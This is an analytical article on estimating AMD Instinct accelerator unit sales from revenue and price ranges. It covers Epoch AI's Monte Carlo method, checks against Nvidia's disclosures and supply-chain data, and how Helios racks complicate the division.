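Analysts have to divide revenue by price separately for each model. In a hypothetical example, AMD earns $2 billion in a quarter, half from chips that cost $12,500 and half from chips that cost $23,500. Dividing each half by its own price gives about 80,000 of the cheaper chips and 42,600 of the more expensive ones, a total of 122,600. Dividing the whole $2 billion by $18,000, the midpoint of the two prices, gives about 111,000, which is 9% too few because AMD sells more of the cheaper chips for the same revenue.

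Revenue, product mix and prices are all uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each input from a range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of a 90% interval. These intervals depend on the ranges Epoch AI chose, so if AMD's real average price lies outside its range, more draws will not reveal it.

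Epoch AI originally treated every price within a range as equally likely. In January 2026 it switched to a log-normal distribution, which gives more weight to prices near the middle. It reports that the change had only a minor effect on the results.

### Where the prices come from

| Model | Description | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| MI250X | Older GPU, launched in 2021 | $8,000–12,000 |
| MI300A | Combined CPU and GPU for supercomputers | $6,000–7,500 |
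| MI300X | Main AI model of 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| MI325X | MI300X with more memory | $10,000–20,000 |
| MI350X | 2025 generation | $22,000–25,000 |
| MI355X | Faster, higher-power version of the MI350X | $25,000–30,000 |

These ranges are estimates, not AMD list prices. Epoch AI derived the MI300A price by dividing the cost of El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, by the number of chips in it. For the MI300X, it used a report in Tom's Hardware and an estimate from the bank Citi that Microsoft paid about $10,000 per chip. The MI350X and MI355X ranges come from articles on the investment site Seeking Alpha, and the MI250X range comes from Massed Compute, which rents out GPUs. Epoch AI cites no report for the MI325X. It set the low end of that range at $10,000 because it assumed the largest cloud companies got discounts while demand was weak.

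The Citi figure is at the bottom of the range, but it deserves extra weight because Microsoft is a very large buyer. If other large buyers paid about the same, the average MI300X price was closer to $10,000 than to the $12,500 midpoint. At $10,000, the same revenue would represent 25% more chips than at the midpoint.

### Counting the chips sold in 2024

The easiest year to check by hand is 2024, because AMD gave a dollar figure for Instinct revenue. At MI300X prices of $10,000–15,000, $5 billion in revenue corresponds to between 333,000 and 500,000 chips.

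Analysts can refine the estimate slightly by counting El Capitan's chips separately. The supercomputer contains about 44,500 MI300A chips, which cost roughly $270–330 million at $6,000–7,500 each. Subtracting that from the $5 billion of Instinct revenue, dividing the rest by MI300X prices and adding back the 44,500 chips gives a total of roughly 355,000–520,000 accelerators. The true number could be a little higher because the $5 billion is a minimum.

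Epoch AI's 480,000 is in the upper part of this range. The table shows its median estimates in thousands of chips, as of January 2026. The totals are sums of those medians, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Quarter | MI250X | MI300A | MI300X | MI325X | MI350X and MI355X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 30 | 4 | 34 | – | – | 68 |
| Q2 2024 | 7 | 10 | 81 | – | – | 98 |
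| Q3 2024 | 4 | 44 | 94 | – | – | 142 |
| Q4 2024 | 4 | 52 | 115 | – | – | 171 |
| Q1 2025 | – | 5 | 85 | 33 | – | 122 |
| Q2 2025 | – | – | 46 | 27 | 4 | 77 |
| Q3 2025 | – | – | 46 | 20 | 49 | 114 |

The MI300A column looks too high. It adds up to about 110,000 chips for 2024, well over twice the number in El Capitan. According to Epoch AI's documentation, most of the El Capitan chips arrived in the second and third quarters and sales fell afterward, yet Epoch's fourth-quarter estimate is the highest of the year. Other supercomputers use the MI300A too, but they seem unlikely to account for another 65,000 chips. If AMD sold only the 44,500 in El Capitan that year, about $440 million of revenue would move to the MI300X, equivalent to 35,000 of those chips. These would partly offset the drop in MI300A chips, so the 2024 total would fall only modestly, to about 450,000.

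Epoch AI's intervals for single models are wide, such as 93,000–143,000 for the MI300X in the fourth quarter of 2024. Adding up all the low ends and all the high ends for 2024 gives a range of 359,000–625,000. This is too wide to be a 90% interval for the year, because the total would reach either end only if every estimate were wrong in the same direction, and if one model's share of revenue is too high, another's must be too low.

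### How the product mix changes the count

By the third quarter of 2025, AMD was selling chips at very different prices. Epoch AI estimates Instinct revenue that quarter at $1.7–2.4 billion, which corresponds to 57,000–109,000 chips at MI350-series prices or 113,000–240,000 at MI300X prices. These ranges do not overlap, so the number of chips would be very uncertain even if the exact revenue were known.

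AMD was selling both generations, so the number of chips lies between these extremes. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that the MI350 series made up about 58% of Instinct revenue but only 43% of the chips, and that the average price was about $18,000 per chip. Dividing the narrower revenue range of $1.8–2.05 billion, which accounts for Hu's remark about GPU growth, by that average gives about 100,000–114,000 chips.

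Because of this shift in mix, unit sales can fall while revenue rises. Epoch AI's figures imply that Instinct revenue grew from about $1.8 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 to $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while the number of chips fell by a third. Their combined computing power barely changed, with each quarter's chips equivalent to a little over 200,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs in theoretical peak speed.

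Over the full year, too, AMD may have sold fewer Instinct chips while earning more revenue from them. In later work on chip components, Epoch AI put 2025 Instinct revenue at about $7.2 billion. Subtracting its estimates for the first three quarters leaves roughly $2.5 billion for the fourth, or about 140,000 chips at the third quarter's average price. That brings the 2025 total to about 450,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 for 2024, on roughly 40% more revenue. But the fourth-quarter price is a guess. A larger share of MI350-series chips would have raised it, and renewed sales of the older MI308 would have lowered it.

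### Testing the method on Nvidia

Epoch AI uses much the same method for Nvidia, which has disclosed unit numbers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave totals through October 2025 for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and for its successor, Blackwell. Both exclude China. (Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but was counting the two pieces of silicon in each one separately.)

| Generation | Epoch AI's estimate | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
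|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

This is a good result for a model built from earnings comments and press reports. The combined total is closer than either part, which suggests that Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper or used Blackwell prices that are slightly too high. Either error would lower the Blackwell count.

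The Hopper comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI had already used Nvidia's disclosure to adjust its price assumptions. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made its Nvidia prices too high. The corrected estimate of H100 and H200 chips was then higher than the number Nvidia appeared to have sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to the original estimate.

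Nvidia's accelerator numbers are easier to estimate than AMD's because Nvidia publishes revenue from AI computing products separately from networking and often indicates how much came from each generation. For AMD, Epoch AI has to estimate Instinct revenue first. Errors of 8–15% are therefore probably close to the best one can expect for an individual AMD generation.

Estimates made without a revenue figure can be far off, as happened with Trainium2, a chip Amazon designs for its own data centers. Using an early version of Epoch AI's method, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) put the number deployed by the end of 2025 at 2–3 million, based mainly on the size of two data center sites. Amazon then disclosed a total of just over 1.4 million. The AMD model has a firmer basis, at least for 2024, but its intervals also depend on judgment about what is plausible.

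### Checks from the supply chain

Another way to test the AMD figures is to ask whether AMD's suppliers could have provided the parts. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory and a packaging process called CoWoS, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC mounts processor and memory chips together on a wafer and then cuts it into finished packages. Epoch AI converts its chip counts into wafers:

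CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

It makes a similar calculation for memory and compares the results with other analysts' estimates.

| Measure for AMD | Epoch AI | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) |
| CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Share of high-bandwidth memory by value, 2025 | 7% | 10% (TrendForce) |

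The wafer figures agree within 10%, so Epoch AI's unit counts are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two. The memory figures agree less closely. The difference between 7% and 10% of a market worth about $35 billion is about $1 billion of memory, which suggests more AMD chips than Epoch AI counted, while the wafer comparison suggests slightly fewer. The memory figures also depend on what AMD paid per gigabyte and how much it bought in advance, so the wafer comparison is probably the better test.

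The chip count could be wrong even though the wafer totals agree. JP Morgan's numbers are also estimates, and Epoch AI had to estimate how many AMD packages fit on a wafer.

The wafer figures also include chips that AMD made but had not sold. Epoch AI estimates these partly from AMD's balance sheet, which listed $2.5 billion of finished goods at the end of March 2026. AMD does not disclose how much of that was Instinct, so Epoch AI assumes 15–70%, with a median of 40%, or about $1 billion. Companies value inventory at what it cost to make, so $1 billion of inventory represents many more chips than $1 billion of sales. Epoch AI also adds back the MI308 chips behind AMD's $800 million charge, since making them used wafers and memory whether or not they sold.

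Epoch AI is more confident in its annual component estimates than in its quarterly ones, because the quarterly figures depend on guesses about when AMD's suppliers made each part.

### Counts by customer

Adding up known purchases by individual customers would give a minimum for AMD's sales. The count of 44,500 chips in El Capitan is fairly reliable, but it is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's total for 2024. Most of the rest went to cloud and AI companies, which seldom disclose how many chips they buy.

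Research firms such as Omdia estimate how many chips each customer buys, but these estimates can vary widely. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. Production data from another research firm, SemiAnalysis, suggest about 500,000 when scaled to Amazon's later disclosure. Epoch AI did not resolve the discrepancy and gave a range of 200,000 to 1 million for the older models alone. Outside counts of AMD chips at Microsoft or Meta deserve similar caution, especially if they combine different models.

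### Why Helios makes the division harder

The old method of dividing revenue by the price per chip still roughly works for the third quarter of 2026, because AMD had only just begun shipping the MI450 series. At MI350-series prices of $22,000–30,000, Instinct revenue of $2.8–4.0 billion corresponds to about 93,000–182,000 chips. Those prices date from 2025, and customers may have negotiated different ones since.

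From the fourth quarter, much of the revenue should come from Helios racks. Besides its 72 GPUs, each rack contains 18 EPYC CPUs, Pensando networking chips and switches, according to TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* (2026). An analyst who divides all of AMD's revenue from a rack by the price of a GPU will overestimate the number of GPUs.

Dividing a rack's revenue by the price of a GPU overstates the number of GPUs, because the revenue also includes CPUs. AMD's launch slides put a Helios rack at about 4,600 CPU cores, or 256 for each of its 18 CPUs, and give a list price of $14,904 for the 256-core EPYC 9996. If Helios uses CPUs at about that price, a rack has $268,000 of CPUs, or $3,700 for each of its 72 GPUs. Suppose AMD charges $40,000 per GPU, which is an invented figure. The GPUs and CPUs in a rack would then bring in about $3.15 million, and dividing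 that by $40,000 gives almost 79 GPUs, which is 9% too many. Including networking would increase the error, but large customers probably pay less than list price for the CPUs, which would reduce it.

Epoch AI dealt with a similar problem in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. It found whole-rack estimates of $36,000–49,000 per GPU and lowered its price range to $33,000–42,000, partly because Nvidia reports networking revenue separately. AMD does not report it separately, so outsiders cannot make that adjustment from its accounts.

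The price of a rack may also be higher than what AMD earns on it. TBR reports that companies including Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro will offer Helios systems. These companies may add their own parts, services and profit to the price. An analyst who used a press report of that price to estimate AMD's revenue per GPU would then get too high a figure, and dividing AMD's revenue by that figure would give too few chips.

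The OpenAI and Meta warrants also cause an undercount because they lower recorded revenue per chip. If they lowered it by 10%, dividing recorded revenue by the billed price would give 90 chips for every 100 that AMD sold. Bundling has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

If AMD or its customers disclose how many Helios racks they have shipped or installed, analysts can multiply by 72, the number of GPUs in each rack, to get a GPU count without needing a price.

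### Chips made, sold and running

Revenue measures sales, but AMD makes chips before it sells them, and customers need time to install them. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, but the gap can be much longer. Epoch AI dates the production of the written-down MI308 chips mostly to late 2024 and early 2025, yet AMD sold some of them only in the fourth quarter of 2025. Those chips count toward production in one period and sales in a later one, and any that AMD never sells count only toward production.

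In its sales data, Epoch AI aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, even if they are not yet online. It does not subtract retired chips, and its AMD data start in 2024. Its total of 793,000 chips through September 2025 is therefore an estimate of sales over that period, not of how many Instinct accelerators were running at the end of it.

The gap between chips sold and chips running should matter more as Helios deployments grow. AMD planned to begin shipping the racks late in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI expected to start bringing them online in the fourth, according to TBR. Anthropic plans to begin deploying its first gigawatt of Helios systems in the first half of 2027. AMD may record revenue from some of these chips a quarter or more before they start running, particularly if a server maker buys them first and builds the racks.
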